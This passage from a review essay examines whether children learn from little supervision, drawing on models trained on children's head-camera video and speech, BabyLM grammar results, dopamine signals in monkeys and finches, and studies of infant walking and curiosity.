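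Hojin Jang and Frank Tong repeated the test and found the same benefit for faces. With other objects, however, the networks lost their tolerance of blur after they were trained on sharp pictures. Blurred vision in infancy therefore can't explain why adults recognise blurred objects so well, at least not through this mechanism. The evidence from the children is inconclusive, because they missed years of ordinary sight as well as the blurred months, and their vision usually stays weak after surgery. Either could cause trouble with faces.

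## What models learn from a child's share of data

Sinha's and Tong's groups used networks to test one idea about early vision. Researchers can test the claim about supervision more directly by training a network only on roughly what a child sees or hears and measuring what it learns.

If a network starts from random weights and learns to find the boundaries between objects from one child's unlabeled video, the video must contain enough information to learn this without labels. If the network fails, the problem could be the video or the network, and we can't tell which from the failure alone.

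The review *Computational modeling of early language learning from acoustic speech and audiovisual input* (2026) points out that every such study needs a model of the child's environment, a model of the learner, and a model of the outcome, meaning a test of what the learner has acquired. Any of the three can mislead. For instance, speech researchers have tended to judge a model most successful when it divides up speech as a trained linguist would, although it is unclear whether babies represent speech that way.

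A model's success shows that its method can learn from as little data as a child gets, but children may learn in a different way.

### Learning to see from head-camera video

Networks used to learn little from video recorded from a child's viewpoint. Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026) note in *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners* that label-free methods did much worse when trained on such video than on collections such as ImageNet, perhaps because the camera shakes, objects block one another and a child visits few places. Researchers also had to train an extra classifier with labels before such a network could answer any particular question, and children get no such training.

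Their own network, the Zero-shot World Model (ZWM), learns from pairs of video frames between 150 and 450 milliseconds apart. It receives the whole of the first frame, f₁, and a random tenth of the second, f₂, cut into small squares. It then has to fill in the rest:

f̂₂ = Ψ(f₁, a tenth of f₂)

Training adjusts the network Ψ to reduce the squared difference between its prediction f̂₂ and the real f₂. A tenth of a frame shows too little of the colours and textures, so the network has to get those from the first frame. It uses the few visible squares of the second frame to infer how the camera and the objects have moved.

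The researchers don't train ZWM further for any task. They get answers by changing its input slightly and comparing its predictions. To find the outline of a mug, they shift a small square of the mug in one frame, as though it had moved, and count whatever the network predicts will move with it as part of the mug. To judge which of two points is nearer, they give the network views from two side-by-side cameras and measure how far each point shifts between them.

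The team trained one version, BabyZWM, on 868 hours of head-camera video from 34 children aged about five months to five years. This comes to about three months of waking life. The researchers tested it on four abilities:

- *Optical flow* (following points from one frame to the next). On real videos, BabyZWM was competitive with specialised systems trained with labels. It was slightly worse than they were on computer-generated ones.
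- *Depth.* It judged which of two points was further away more than 90% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. This matched systems that estimate depth from a single image, which is a harder problem than using two views. A label-trained system that also used two views did better.
- *Segmentation* (finding the outline of an object). It rivalled several systems trained on a large labelled collection and did slightly worse than SAM2, which learned from a great many human annotations.
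- *Short physical events.* It predicted what happens when a hand pushes, lifts or separates one or two objects. It scored close to 100% in almost every category.

V-JEPA2 and DINOv3, two leading label-free methods, did worse than BabyZWM on the same children's video. DINOv3 learns to describe different views of one image in the same way. V-JEPA2 predicts an abstract summary of a video's hidden parts instead of their pixels, the kind of prediction LeCun favours. V-JEPA2 scored close to 100% on physical events after its usual training but not after training on the children's video. BabyZWM also beat both at optical flow. When researchers switched V-JEPA2 from its usual training data to the children's video, its match with recordings from higher visual areas of human and monkey brains fell by 10.4%, while ZWM's fell by about 2%.

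Some of ZWM's lead comes from how researchers get answers out of it. V-JEPA2 and DINOv3 have no built-in way to give answers without labels, so Aw and colleagues designed a simpler method for them that compares the features of different patches. With this method, BabyZWM still did better than both models on flow and depth but fell behind DINOv3 on segmentation.

V-JEPA2 failed to learn how pushed objects move from a child's video, but a network of a different design learned it from the same video without labels. One model's failure therefore doesn't show that the video is too poor to learn from, or that children need more supervision.

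The hardest version of the test used 132 hours of footage from a single child, recorded between the ages of 9 and 30 months and equal to about 13 days of waking life. The network trained on it did about as well as BabyZWM on most tasks. So did networks that saw the footage only once, in order of the child's age, with clips shuffled only within windows of five minutes, half an hour or a day. Most networks see their data many times in random order, so their training was unusually close to a child's situation.

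ZWM does have some knowledge built in. When the researchers hid equal shares of both frames instead of most of the second, performance dropped substantially, so the choice of what to hide matters a great deal. They also wrote the short routines that turn predictions into answers. The routine that outlines the mug assumes that parts which move together belong to one object, and a large part of knowing what an object is consists in knowing that. Aw and colleagues accept that a child would have to be born with something like these routines, and call their position "architectural nativism". They still think the results count against the idea that babies need innate concepts of objects. Someone who holds that idea could reply that the routine *is* such a concept. (The section on what evolution supplies returns to this.)

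The physical test is lenient. The researchers give the network the hand's final position and count a prediction as correct if it is closer to the real outcome than the starting frame was. The network processes two frames at a time, so it can't keep track of a ball that has gone behind a sofa, and the team did not test object permanence. The benchmark also did not test whether the network's predictions account for weight. When the future is uncertain, those predictions blur. ZWM also learns no names or categories, so it can find the edge of a mug without identifying it as a mug.

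### Learning what words refer to

Names are harder to learn without help, because someone has to say them. A 2024 study in *Science*, led by Wai Keen Vong of New York University, used 61 hours of video from one child, Sam, recorded between the ages of 6 and 25 months. Assuming ten waking hours a day, this is about 1% of what Sam saw and heard in that time.

The team paired still frames with written transcripts of what people said at that moment. Vong and Lake (2025), in *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning through a child's egocentric input*, explain how the method works. One network turns each frame into a list of numbers, v, and another turns each utterance into a list of the same length, u. Training then reduces

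L = −(1/N) Σᵢ log [ exp(vᵢ·uᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(vᵢ·uⱼ/τ) ]

where N is the number of frames in a batch, vᵢ·uⱼ measures how similar frame i is to utterance j, and τ is a constant, here 0.07. The fraction approaches 1 when a frame is much more similar to its own utterance than to the others. If its similarity is 0.3 to its own utterance and 0.1 to each of three others, the fraction is about 0.85. A second formula does the same for each utterance. If people say "ball" more often when a ball is in view than when it isn't, the word and the sight gradually become similar.

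The team tested the network by giving it a word and four frames from Sam's videos and measuring how often it picked the frame that matched the word. The test covered 22 common objects and places, with 100 trials for each. The network scored 61.6%, compared with 25% for guessing. CLIP, which had trained on far more pictures and captions, scored 66.7%. The network also recognised many objects in pictures from outside Sam's home, though Vong and Lake describe its performance on those 64 categories as modest.

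Scientific American's *A Camera-Wearing Baby Taught an AI to Learn Words* reports that the network did very well on "sand" and "car" but no better than chance on "hand" and "room". Brenden Lake, the study's senior author, said that these strengths and weaknesses don't match the words children learn fastest. Linda Smith called the work an elegant demonstration but not sufficient evidence of what happens when a child learns language. The test may explain some of the errors, because a hand can easily appear in any of the four frames, and CLIP did poorly on "hand" too. Still, if children learned words the way this network does, one would expect their early vocabularies to be more like the network's.

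Vong and Lake then checked whether the result depended on Sam. They used software to transcribe about 500 hours of video from three children into 266,000 utterances, and trained separate networks for each child. On a new test with 41 categories, again with four frames to choose from, the best network for each child scored 51%, 49% and 43%. The lowest score was for a child whose parents often talked to each other about things out of view.

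With about three and a half times as much data from Sam as in the original study, the score on the 22 categories rose only from 61.6% to 63.2%. The extra videos showed the same home and contained much the same talk, so the added hours brought little variety.

A parent who says "ball" while a ball is in view supplies a label, so these networks had supervision in the narrow sense. The labels were occasional and mixed in with a lot of irrelevant talk, and nobody marked which utterances were useful. The studies therefore support the view that ordinary family conversation contains enough labels for learning many common nouns, but they don't show that children learn names without labels.

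The networks' task was also easier than a child's. Their text was already divided into words, whereas a baby has to find the words in a stream of sound. They could go through the same material up to 100 times. Most of the tests used scenes from the child's home, so a network could do well by recognising that family's cups and chairs.

### When words and pictures rarely match

A larger test gave much worse results. Lin, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *EgoBabyVLM*, trained two kinds of network on 863 hours of children's head-camera video, with 673 hours of speech, from BabyView, which ZWM also used. One kind, like CLIP, learned to match frames with utterances. The other, like a chatbot that accepts images, learned to produce the utterance from the frame. The test had about 3,700 questions, on which guessing would score 50%. They covered nouns, adjectives and eight kinds of grammatical construction,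 and used both common and rare words from the speech the networks had heard.

| Training data (similar amounts) | Matching network | Generating network |
|---|---|---|
| Children's head-camera video | 53.6% | 50.5% |
| Instructional videos | 56.1% | 51.5% |
| Photographs with captions | 66.5% | 61.9% |

A version of CLIP that had trained on web data scored 78.8%.

Lin and colleagues blame the weak connection between what children see and what they hear at the same moment. To test this, they gave wrong captions to an increasing share of the photographs. The matching network's score fell from 66.5% to 65.9% with a quarter of the captions wrong, 64.6% with half, 61.2% with three-quarters and 48.8% with all of them.

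These figures show that the connection matters, but they suggest that rare matches are only part of the problem. The network still scored 61.2% when only one caption in four was right, well above the 53.6% from children's video. Tan and colleagues found that about one utterance in eight closely matched a child's view, which is not vastly lower than one in four. The captions were also about twice as long as the utterances children heard and were written to describe the picture, whereas even a matching remark at home may be as vague as "there it is".

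Differences between the tests explain some of the gap between these scores and Vong's. Vong's team asked about common things in frames from the child's own surroundings, while Lin and colleagues included rare words, grammar, and both realistic and cartoon pictures. For example, a network could recognise a ball on Sam's carpet but fail to recognise a drawing of one.

Training on pictures and speech together did not help with language either. On tests of language alone, one text network trained on the children's speech scored 72.4% before joint training with pictures and 71.4% afterwards. Another fell from 58.8% to 54.6%. The results are disappointing for the idea, going back to de Sa, that each sense can teach the other, at least with current methods and this kind of video.

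Lin and colleagues attribute the failure to the networks, since children manage with similar input. They suggest that a better learner would link speech to things that came into view a little earlier or later, follow gaze and pointing, and connect words with actions. Gaze and pointing are a kind of help from other people, but the other two abilities need no teacher. The data are also incomplete, because a head camera doesn't record exactly where the eyes are looking or what the hands feel, and the 863 hours come to only about 25 per child. Any of these problems could explain the near-chance scores, so the scores don't show how much supervision children need.

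### Learning words from sound

A group led by Uri Hasson at Princeton has since built models from raw sound. *Нейросеть обучили по аудиозаписям тысячи дней из языковой среды младенцев* (Кузнецова–Фантони, 2026), a news article on the Russian science site N + 1, describes the group's study in *Science*. The researchers used recordings of the speech around eight children during their first 1,000 days to build a separate model for each child, with no knowledge of language built in. One part of each model cut the sound into 20-millisecond pieces, and the other learned to predict the next piece from those before it.

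The models heard the recordings day by day, in the order each child had heard them, and replayed the day's material every "night" to imitate what the brain seems to do during sleep. They took about one simulated year to learn the sounds of English, then learned several thousand words at almost the same pace as real children.

Models that received only part of a child's recordings learned far fewer words, probably because a word has to come up many times to be learned. Models without the nightly repetition learned words poorly even when they received plenty of speech during the day.

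This is good evidence that what a child hears contains enough information to learn the sounds and forms of many words without labels, rewards or corrections. But the models heard speech without seeing anything, and knowing that "spoon" is a word is much less than knowing what a spoon is. The matching pace also contrasts with Frank's finding that word learning speeds up in children but not in language models. The two studies used different models, and similar growth curves can have different causes.

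### Grammar from 10 million or 100 million words

Grammar has attracted the most work of this kind, because many linguists have argued that children hear too little to learn it without inherited help (see the section on what evolution supplies). Since 2023, the BabyLM Challenge, an annual competition, has asked researchers to train language models on at most 10 million or 100 million words. At Frank's average rate, a child would hear 10 million words in about 18 months and 100 million in about 15 years. Jumelet, Fourtassi and colleagues (2025) also estimate, in *BabyBabelLM*, that an English learner hears fewer than 100 million words by maturity.

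The best-known test is BLiMP, a set of 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar, such as "The keys to the shed are here" and "The keys to the shed is here". A model gets a pair right if it gives the correct sentence a higher probability. Random guessing scores about 50%, and individual people score close to 90%.

*Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports results from four tracks. In two, models learned only from text. In another, they also learned from captioned pictures, and in the fourth, they could interact with a larger language model that acted as a teacher. The "language" score below combines tests of grammar, world knowledge and understanding. The overall score is the average of the language score and a measure of how closely a model resembles people, for example in whether the words it assigns low probability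 are the ones that slow human readers down.

| Track | Word limit | Best language score | Best overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 100 million | 63.0 | 43.5 |
| Text only | 10 million | 58.3 | 42.3 |
| Text and pictures | 100 million | 55.8 | 31.1 |
| Interaction with a teacher | 100 million | 54.4 | 37.6 |

Text-only models with 10 million words therefore did better than models with pictures or a teacher, which could use ten times as many words. Another team, in the *Proceedings of the First BabyLM Workshop*, also found that models trained with pictures do worse on language-only tests.

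Much of the gap between the tracks in the table may come from the design of the models. The top text-only scores at 100 million words came from the organisers' GPT-BERT baseline, which learns both by predicting the next word and by filling in hidden ones. Their baseline for the interaction track used GPT-2, an older and simpler design. It scored slightly lower on language than a GPT-2 trained only on text (54.1 against 55.4) and slightly higher overall (37.3 against 36.2). The picture track received only one entry, which also makes the comparison less clear.

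Nor did the interaction resemble a conversation between a parent and a child. In the baseline, the student model read the first half of a passage and wrote the rest, and a teacher model rewrote its version. The student then trained on the corrected text and learned to prefer it to its own. In the winning entry, the student completed stories and received a score for coherence, readability and creativity, which it used as a reward. Teacher and student had no shared surroundings to talk about, so the weak results say little about how much children gain from replies. (The section on feedback from other people looks at the evidence on that.)

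Models acquired some abilities from about as many words as a child hears. According to Charpentier and colleagues, a few models matched a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama on BLiMP, a test of grammar, but were well behind it on tests of understanding. Other abilities needed more data. On a test that asked for the past tense of invented verbs such as "veed", performance began to improve only after 10 to 50 million words. Models trained on 100 million words were also much worse than children at noticing when a speaker breaks the unwritten rules of conversation.

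Models trained on a child's share of data also couldn't reliably learn a task from a few examples in the prompt. Charpentier and colleagues cite evidence that the internal mechanism for this appears only after training on 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. Even the lower figure is more than four times the number of words that Frank's very well-read 20-year-old has heard and read.

The 2026 BabyLM challenge made pictures and teachers optional in the text tracks. Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues (2026) explain in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* that too few teams had entered the separate tracks for them. They add that no interactive entry had beaten the text-only ones and no picture entry had beaten the baselines.

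Scores from the 2026 season did not change the picture much. The best English BLiMP score on the leaderboard in May was 80.75%, according to *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026). In July, *Looped GPT-BERT* (2026) reported 71.19% for a model with 12 million parameters trained on 10 million words, about the same as a GPT-BERT two and a half times its size. The smaller model scored 15.78% on a test of remembering which objects are in which boxes, which is no better than guessing if the test still offered five answers, as it did in 2025. On a test of everyday knowledge where guessing gives 50%, *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) reported 59.54%, the highest score so far among models trained on 100 million words. A separate contest for Chinese, described in *The First ChineseBabyLM Challenge* (2026), drew 18 teams.

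### How childlike the training is

The BabyLM rules limit the number of words a model trains on, but the text need not be what a child would hear. In the 2025 collection for the 100-million-word track, 29 million words came from transcripts of talk with children, and the rest from sources such as film subtitles, children's books and a simplified Wikipedia. Teams could also use their own texts. Choshen and colleagues cleaned the collection for 2026 because a study had found more hateful and toxic sentences in it than in the training data of some larger models.

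In *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning*, Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026) compared the best models from the first three challenges with related studies. The top BLiMP scores were 81% with 10 million words and 86% with 100 million, still below the human level. Both came from the 2024 GPT-BERT, and only about 10% of its training text was speech to children. The winner of the 10-million-word track for language tasks in 2025 used no speech to children.

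Training on language like what children hear made little consistent difference. In one study, GPT-2 models trained on 4.3 million words got the same BLiMP score whether the words came from conversations with children or from Wikipedia. In another, a mixture closer to what children hear did better than Wikipedia on constructions that linguists consider especially hard to learn. Putting simpler material first, as parents roughly do, has not consistently helped either. Models improved more when the training method selected what to emphasize, for instance by hiding the words the model predicted worst.

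Bazin and colleagues conclude that these models and children probably learn in different ways. They argue that if the models were like children, more childlike data should have changed the results. This inference seems too quick. Children in some communities hear very little speech addressed to them and still learn to talk, so the kind of language they hear might not matter much for their grammar either. The effect may also depend on what one measures. In a study that Jumelet and colleagues cite, German models learned grammar better from complex sentences but words better from fragments.

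Objections to how the models are trained are harder to answer. Most of these models go through their text between 3 and 10 times, so a model with 100 million words can process a billion, while a child hears each sentence once. The organisers of the early challenges argued that people can return to remembered speech, and Hasson's models did benefit from nightly repetition. But repeating each day's speech once is very different from going through a whole childhood's speech ten times. Many of the best models also learn to fill in a missing word using the words on both sides, which a listener can't do before hearing the rest of the sentence.

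Success on BLiMP therefore shows that some method can learn a lot of grammar from 100 million written words without anyone marking sentences as right or wrong, but not that children use that method. The failures are just as hard to interpret. Children have nearly adult grammar by about five, after hearing some 50 million words. The GPT-2 models that Bazin and colleagues reviewed barely beat chance at telling well-formed questions from badly formed ones, even after training on that many words. Children may have an inherited preference for certain kinds of rule, or they may gain from hearing a question while they can see what it is about. A different network may also be able to learn the rule from the same text, as ZWM succeeded in learning from video where V-JEPA2 failed. None of these explanations requires anyone to correct the child's grammar.

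## Feedback from acting in the world

The networks in these studies learned from recordings of someone else's life, whereas a child produces much of its own data by acting. It turns its head, drops a spoon or says "ba", and observes what happens. Researchers in the reinforcement-learning tradition think that animals learn mainly from such consequences, and that a child who only watched would miss most of what there is to learn.

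### Sutton's case

Richard Sutton holds an unusually strong form of this view. "Supervised learning is not something that happens in nature," he said in a 2025 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast. He argued that psychologists know of two basic kinds of animal learning: predicting what will follow what, and finding out by trial and error which actions work. He gave the example of babies, who wave their hands and move their eyes around without anyone giving them examples of how to do it. He considers school a late exception in a single species, and no basis for a theory of learning.

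His host, Dwarkesh Patel, objected that nobody could work out alone how to hunt a seal in the Arctic, so people must copy their elders. Sutton agreed, but called this "a small thing" on top of trial and error and prediction. (The section on feedback from other people looks at how small it is.)

He made the argument more specific the next year, in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. An animal ultimately acts by contracting its muscles, and nobody ever shows it the right contractions. A teacher can tell a pupil that the capital of France is Paris, but the pupil still has to find out how to move their tongue and lips to say it. Javed, who founded a company with Sutton, added that copying the teacher's exact movements wouldn't work anyway, because they would make a different sound in a mouth of a different shape.

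Sutton is right about muscles in almost every case. Even a parent who folds a child's fingers around a pencil shows the child a position, not how hard to grip. But the debate over how many labels children get is mostly about names and facts, and the pupil did get the fact about Paris from the teacher. Sutton defines supervision about as narrowly as Hernandez-Garcia defines it broadly, and both conclusions depend largely on those definitions.

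Sutton also gives reward a smaller role than his reputation suggests. When Patel asked how animals could learn so much from a signal that carries so little information, Sutton answered that reward shapes what they do, but they learn what the world is like from everything they sense after they act. LeCun could accept most of that, but the two still disagree about whether a learner has to act to learn well.

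### Teaching signals in the brain

The best-known learning signal in the brain involves dopamine, a chemical messenger. In the 1990s, Wolfram Schultz recorded from dopamine neurons in monkeys and found that they fired more when juice arrived unexpectedly. Once a monkey had learned that a light came before the juice, the neurons responded to the light instead, and if the juice then failed to come, their firing dropped. As Kasdin, Duffy and colleagues (2025) explain in *Natural behaviour is learned through dopamine-mediated reinforcement*, neuroscientists think that these neurons report a reward prediction error, the difference between the reward and what the animal expected:

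δ = R − V, and then V ← V + αδ

Here R is the reward, V is the expected reward, and α sets how fast the expectation changes.

Suppose the reward is one drop of juice, the monkey at first expects nothing, and α is 0.2. The first drop gives an error of 1, and the expectation rises to 0.2. The second gives an error of 0.8, and the expectation rises to 0.36. After ten drops, the monkey expects 0.89 of a drop, so another drop would teach it little. If the eleventh drop doesn't come, the error is −0.89 and the expectation falls to 0.71.

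This simple version doesn't explain why the neurons came to respond to the light. Sutton's method, temporal-difference learning, explains this by counting a change in expectation as a kind of reward. In his chess example, a player who takes an opponent's piece thinks a win is more likely. If the estimated chance of winning rises from 50% to 70%, the move immediately counts as a reward of 0.2, even if the game lasts another hour. In the same way, the light raises the monkey's expectation of juice before any juice arrives.

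The error is a single number that shows whether the outcome was better or worse than expected, but not what the animal should have done instead.

The cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps control movement, seems to receive more specific feedback. Each of its main output cells gets a great many weak inputs and one very strong one, called a climbing fibre. Around 1970, David Marr and James Albus separately proposed that the climbing fibre signals errors, and that each signal changes the weak inputs that were active at the time.

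An eye reflex shows how this could work. When someone turns their head to the left, their eyes turn to the right by the same amount, which keeps the view steady. If they put on glasses that magnify, their eyes turn too little and the scene slides across the retina with every turn of the head. Climbing fibres signal this sliding and its direction, and within days the reflex becomes stronger. Because the signal includes a direction, it is close to a correction, whereas dopamine signals only whether the result was better or worse than before.

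Kenji Doya proposed in 1999 that the cerebellum specialises in supervised learning, the basal ganglia (a group of structures deep in the brain that receive much of its dopamine) in reinforcement learning, and the cerebral cortex in unsupervised learning. Recordings in mice have since shown that climbing fibres, which carry signals into the cerebellum, can respond to rewards too, so the division is less strict than he suggested. Still, the cerebellum is strong evidence against the claim that nothing like supervised learning happens in nature.

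Sutton could reply that nobody corrects the eyes. The error signal comes from the learner's own retina, and evolution and early development provide the wiring that turns a leftward slide of the image into the right change in eye movement. Mathematically, the reflex learns with supervision, but not in the narrow sense of the term.

### Finches that practise alone

Reward can also come from within the animal. A young male zebra finch memorises his father's song, then babbles for weeks, gradually coming closer to it. His food doesn't depend on how well he sings. Two studies published in *Nature* in March 2025 measured dopamine in young males as they practised.

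Kasdin and colleagues raised six male birds with their parents until they were about 47 days old, by which time they should have memorised the song, and then isolated them. From day 61 to day 100, a light-based sensor measured dopamine in Area X, the part of the basal ganglia that deals with singing. The researchers followed 25 syllables (the separate sounds in a song) and described each rendition by 124 acoustic measurements. They counted a rendition as good if it was closer to the bird's eventual adult version than the previous 11 had been on average.

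Dopamine rose after the best renditions for 24 of the 25 syllables and fell after the worst for all 25. The response depended on how a rendition compared with recent attempts, as the formula for δ requires, rather than with the final song. A rendition that would have raised dopamine one week could therefore lower it a few weeks later.

Dopamine also predicted how the song would change. Within a run of 150 renditions, the researchers identified the change in sound that went with the most dopamine. Over the next few hundred renditions that day, the song tended to move in that direction.

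The measure of quality may be circular. If dopamine strengthens whatever sounds it happens to follow, the adult song will consist of those sounds, and the earlier renditions closest to it will be the ones that came with dopamine, whether or not they were good copies of the father's song. But when a bird was taking up an element of his tutor's song, renditions that contained the element came with more dopamine than renditions that didn't, which is evidence against this possibility.

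The researchers say they still have to show that dopamine causes the learning, by switching it on or off for particular syllables while the song develops. The other study, from Duke University, comes closer to showing this. Duke Today's *A Hit of Dopamine Tells Baby Birds When Their Song Practice Is Paying Off* (2025) reports that birds alone in soundproof rooms got more dopamine whenever they sang, and the most when they sang well for their age. When the researchers blocked dopamine in the basal ganglia, the birds kept singing but made less progress. Blocking acetylcholine, another chemical messenger, had a similar effect. "Learning basically comes to a halt," said Richard Mooney, who led the work with John Pearson.

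Learning by trial and error also requires something that generates varied attempts. Ölveczky, Andalman and Fee (2005), in *Vocal Experimentation in the Juvenile Songbird Requires a Basal Ganglia Circuit*, used a drug to silence a brain area called LMAN in young finches. Their songs became much less varied until the drug wore off. Young finches seem to have a circuit that keeps them experimenting with their songs.

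*Striatal Dopamine at Learned Sequence Boundaries Sustains Birdsong* (2026) found that the dopamine signal moves towards the start of the song as the birds grow up, much as it moved from the juice to the light in Schultz's monkeys. Inhibiting that signal in adults gradually made their songs unstable.

The finch supports Sutton on muscles, since nobody shows the bird how to move his vocal organ. But the standard he measures himself against is his father's song. He learned it by listening, before he could sing it, and without it he would have nothing to improve towards. *Correctness is its own reward* describes the general problem: a learner without outside rewards has to build its own measure of good performance, presumably by comparing what it senses with some desired state. In this case, learning from exposure supplies the goal, and reinforcement learning finds the movements that reach it.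 (Adult finches also adjust their songs to the reactions of females, which the next section covers.)

Human speech may develop in a similar way. Dupoux and colleagues note that babies' early sounds don't resemble the language around them, and that babies with hearing loss make these sounds too. But nobody has measured dopamine this closely in a babbling baby, and people usually respond when a baby babbles.

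### Learning to walk

Walking is the best-documented case of practice in human infants. For *How Do You Learn to Walk?* (2012), Karen Adolph's group at New York University filmed infants at play, mostly in a laboratory playroom with toys, stairs and a small slide, and in 15 cases at home. Each video lasted 15 minutes to an hour, with a caregiver present. Earlier studies had mostly had infants walk along a straight path, which they tend not to do on their own.

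Jarrett (2012), in *Why do toddlers bother learning to walk?*, reports that toddlers between 12 and 19 months old averaged 2,368 steps, about 700 metres and 17 falls an hour, although they were moving for only about a third of the time. New walkers also went further and faster than experienced crawlers and, allowing for the time each spent moving, fell no more often. This may be why competent crawlers start walking.

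A toddler who keeps this up for six hours, half a typical waking day, takes about 14,000 steps, travels more than four kilometres and falls about 100 times. These totals are probably too high for an ordinary day, because toddlers can roam freely in a playroom, while at home adults carry them and strap them into high chairs. Franchak, Rousey and Wang (2026), in *Natural Statistics of Infants' Everyday Motor Experiences Relate to Sitting and Walking*, used sensors sewn into leggings to record infants' positions at home for an average of six hours, because short sessions miss meals and other routines. *Daily Quantity of Infant Leg Movement* cites about 9,000 steps a day for toddlers who are learning to walk well, which would mean about 65 falls at the playroom's rate of falls per step.

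Toddlers' step rate also depends on whether a caregiver is playing with them. Adolph told Popular Science that they took about 4,000 steps an hour when the caregiver wasn't.

Even at 9,000 steps a day, a toddler takes about 1.6 million steps in six months, so walking is a poor example of learning from little data. Each step also brings feedback from the eyes, the inner ear, the muscles and the soles of the feet, and these sources can partly replace one another. Javed mentions people who lost the sense of their body's position and could no longer walk, but learned again over two or three years by watching their feet.

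Falling is a poor example of punishment in learning to walk. *Walking and falling* (Ossmy, Han and colleagues, 2024) reviews evidence that infants rarely cry after a fall and are playing again within two seconds. They move as much as before and don't avoid the place or the object involved. Infants are short, light and slow, so a fall releases about an eighteenth of the energy it would if they were adult-sized and walked at adult speed.

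To find out whether such a small penalty helps, Ossmy and colleagues trained a simulated two-legged robot along paths that real infants had taken. They ran 12,500 simulations, varying the penalty for falling from zero to 100 times the standard amount. Robots with no penalty walked furthest and best, and their advantage was larger on paths they had not trained on. The result is suggestive, but the robot could already walk slowly at the start. Training only adjusted settings, such as the size and duration of a step, in a gait that engineers had designed, whereas a baby has to find a gait.

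An infant who isn't bothered by falls could still learn from them. A toddler who falls forwards learns that the last step was too short or too late, even if the fall didn't hurt. Because this feedback includes the direction of the error, it is more like the cerebellum's error signal than a penalty.

Acting in the world gives a child an enormous amount of feedback, so the claim that children get little feedback is wrong if it includes this kind. But almost all of it comes from the child's own senses, in response to movements the child chose to make. No one has to know the right answer, so it is supervision only in the broad sense. An engineer can use this kind of feedback without labels, but would need to give the machine a body, or a good simulation of one, and a great deal of practice.

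### Whether seeing depends on moving

Walking clearly requires practice. A bolder claim is that animals must move in order to learn to see. The most often cited evidence for this is an experiment with kittens by Richard Held and Alan Hein.

In 1963, Richard Held and Alan Hein put pairs of kittens in a carousel with striped walls. One kitten walked in a harness. The other rode in a gondola that a set of bars moved whenever the first kitten moved, so both saw much the same thing. The kittens spent three hours a day there and the rest of their time in the dark. Afterwards, the kittens that had walked stretched out their paws when an experimenter lowered them towards a surface, blinked at approaching objects, and always avoided the deep side of a "visual cliff", a sheet of glass over a drop. The kittens that had ridden did not reliably stretch out their paws or blink, and they chose the deep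 side about as often as the shallow one.

The experiment used only ten pairs of kittens, and its interpretation is disputable. All three tests required the kitten to do something, so the passive kittens may have seen the drop without knowing how to respond. They behaved normally after about two days of moving freely in the light, which suggests that they could already see but lacked coordination between eye and limb, which they learned quickly. They may also have paid less attention to what they saw. Richard Walk and his colleagues later found that kittens that could not walk around learned to judge depth if they had something interesting to watch, such as moving toy cars.

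Held and Hein's group partly answered the objection about attention. They let each kitten walk with only one eye open and carried it with only the other eye open. Afterwards the kittens could guide their movements with the first eye but not with the second. A generally bored or drowsy kitten would have done badly with both. This supports the narrower claim that animals need to move to learn to guide their movements by sight.

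People who have never been able to move normally provide a stronger test of the broad claim. Children with spinal muscular atrophy have severely weak muscles, but the disease largely spares the parts of the brain involved in thinking. James Rivière and Roger Lécuyer found that toddlers with the disease, who had never walked, were as good at finding hidden objects as healthy children of their age. Gilles Vannuscorps and Alfonso Caramazza studied a few adults born with missing or very short arms. These adults recognised and predicted other people's arm movements as well as anyone else did, without ever having made such movements themselves.

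However, everyone in both groups could still move their eyes, turn towards a sound and ask questions, and the children could usually use their hands to some extent. The results show that a child can learn a great deal about space and other people's actions without walking or reaching normally. They don't show what a child who could not act at all would learn, and no ethical study could test that.

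Moving may still speed up learning. Kretch, Franchak and Adolph (2014) cite studies in which babies who crawl are better at following a gaze or a pointing finger than babies who don't yet crawl, and in which walkers cross a room to share an object more often than crawlers do. Crawlers may also be ahead in other ways, so we can't tell from these comparisons how much crawling itself contributes.

### Choosing what to learn about

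Babies can choose where to look before they can walk. Sutton thinks an animal's reward should include a component for understanding its surroundings better, and babies seem to look where there is something to learn. Celeste Kidd and her colleagues showed seven- and eight-month-olds sequences of events on a screen, and found that the babies were most likely to look away when an event was very predictable or very surprising. Francesco Poli and colleagues compared eight-month-olds with a mathematical model of an ideal learner. The babies tended to keep watching a sequence as long as the model was still learning from it.

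These studies show what babies prefer, but not that they learn more as a result. Aimee Stahl and Lisa Feigenson tested learning directly by showing 11-month-olds an event that looked impossible, such as a ball that seemed to roll through a solid wall, and then teaching them that the ball made a certain sound. These babies learned the sound better than babies who had seen the ball stop at the wall. When given the toy to play with, babies who had seen it seem to pass through a wall tended to bang it on the table, and babies who had seen it seem to float tended to drop it, as though they were checking what they had seen.

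To isolate the effect of choosing, researchers can show one child what another child chose, so that both see the same things in the same order but only one decides. Azzurra Ruggeri and colleagues did this with a memory game, and school-age children later recognised more pictures when they had controlled the game themselves. Results with younger children are mixed. Katarina Begus and colleagues found that 16-month-olds were more likely to learn what an object does if they had pointed at it. But when Lena Ackermann and colleagues taught words to 30-month-olds with a tablet app, the toddlers who chose which objects to hear about did worse than those who just watched, perhaps because choosing distracted them.

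Children's choices can also help them learn by improving what they see. Lauren Slone, Linda Smith and Chen Yu recorded 15-month-olds handling toys. The infants who turned the toys more, creating more varied views, gained more words over the next six months. Livelier infants might learn words faster anyway, but differences in temperament can't explain the results of a related study, in which Sven Bambach and colleagues trained image-recognition networks on head-camera pictures from toddlers and parents playing with the same toys. The networks trained on the toddlers' pictures recognised the toys better, so they benefited from the toddlers' actions without acting themselves.

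## Feedback from other people

A child can learn that spoons fall by dropping one, but can learn that "mouses" is wrong only from people who already say "mice". Feedback from other people is therefore closer to supervision in the narrow sense than feedback from the physical world or the child's own body. How much children depend on it varies a lot between learning to talk, to hunt and to do long division.

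### Correcting grammar

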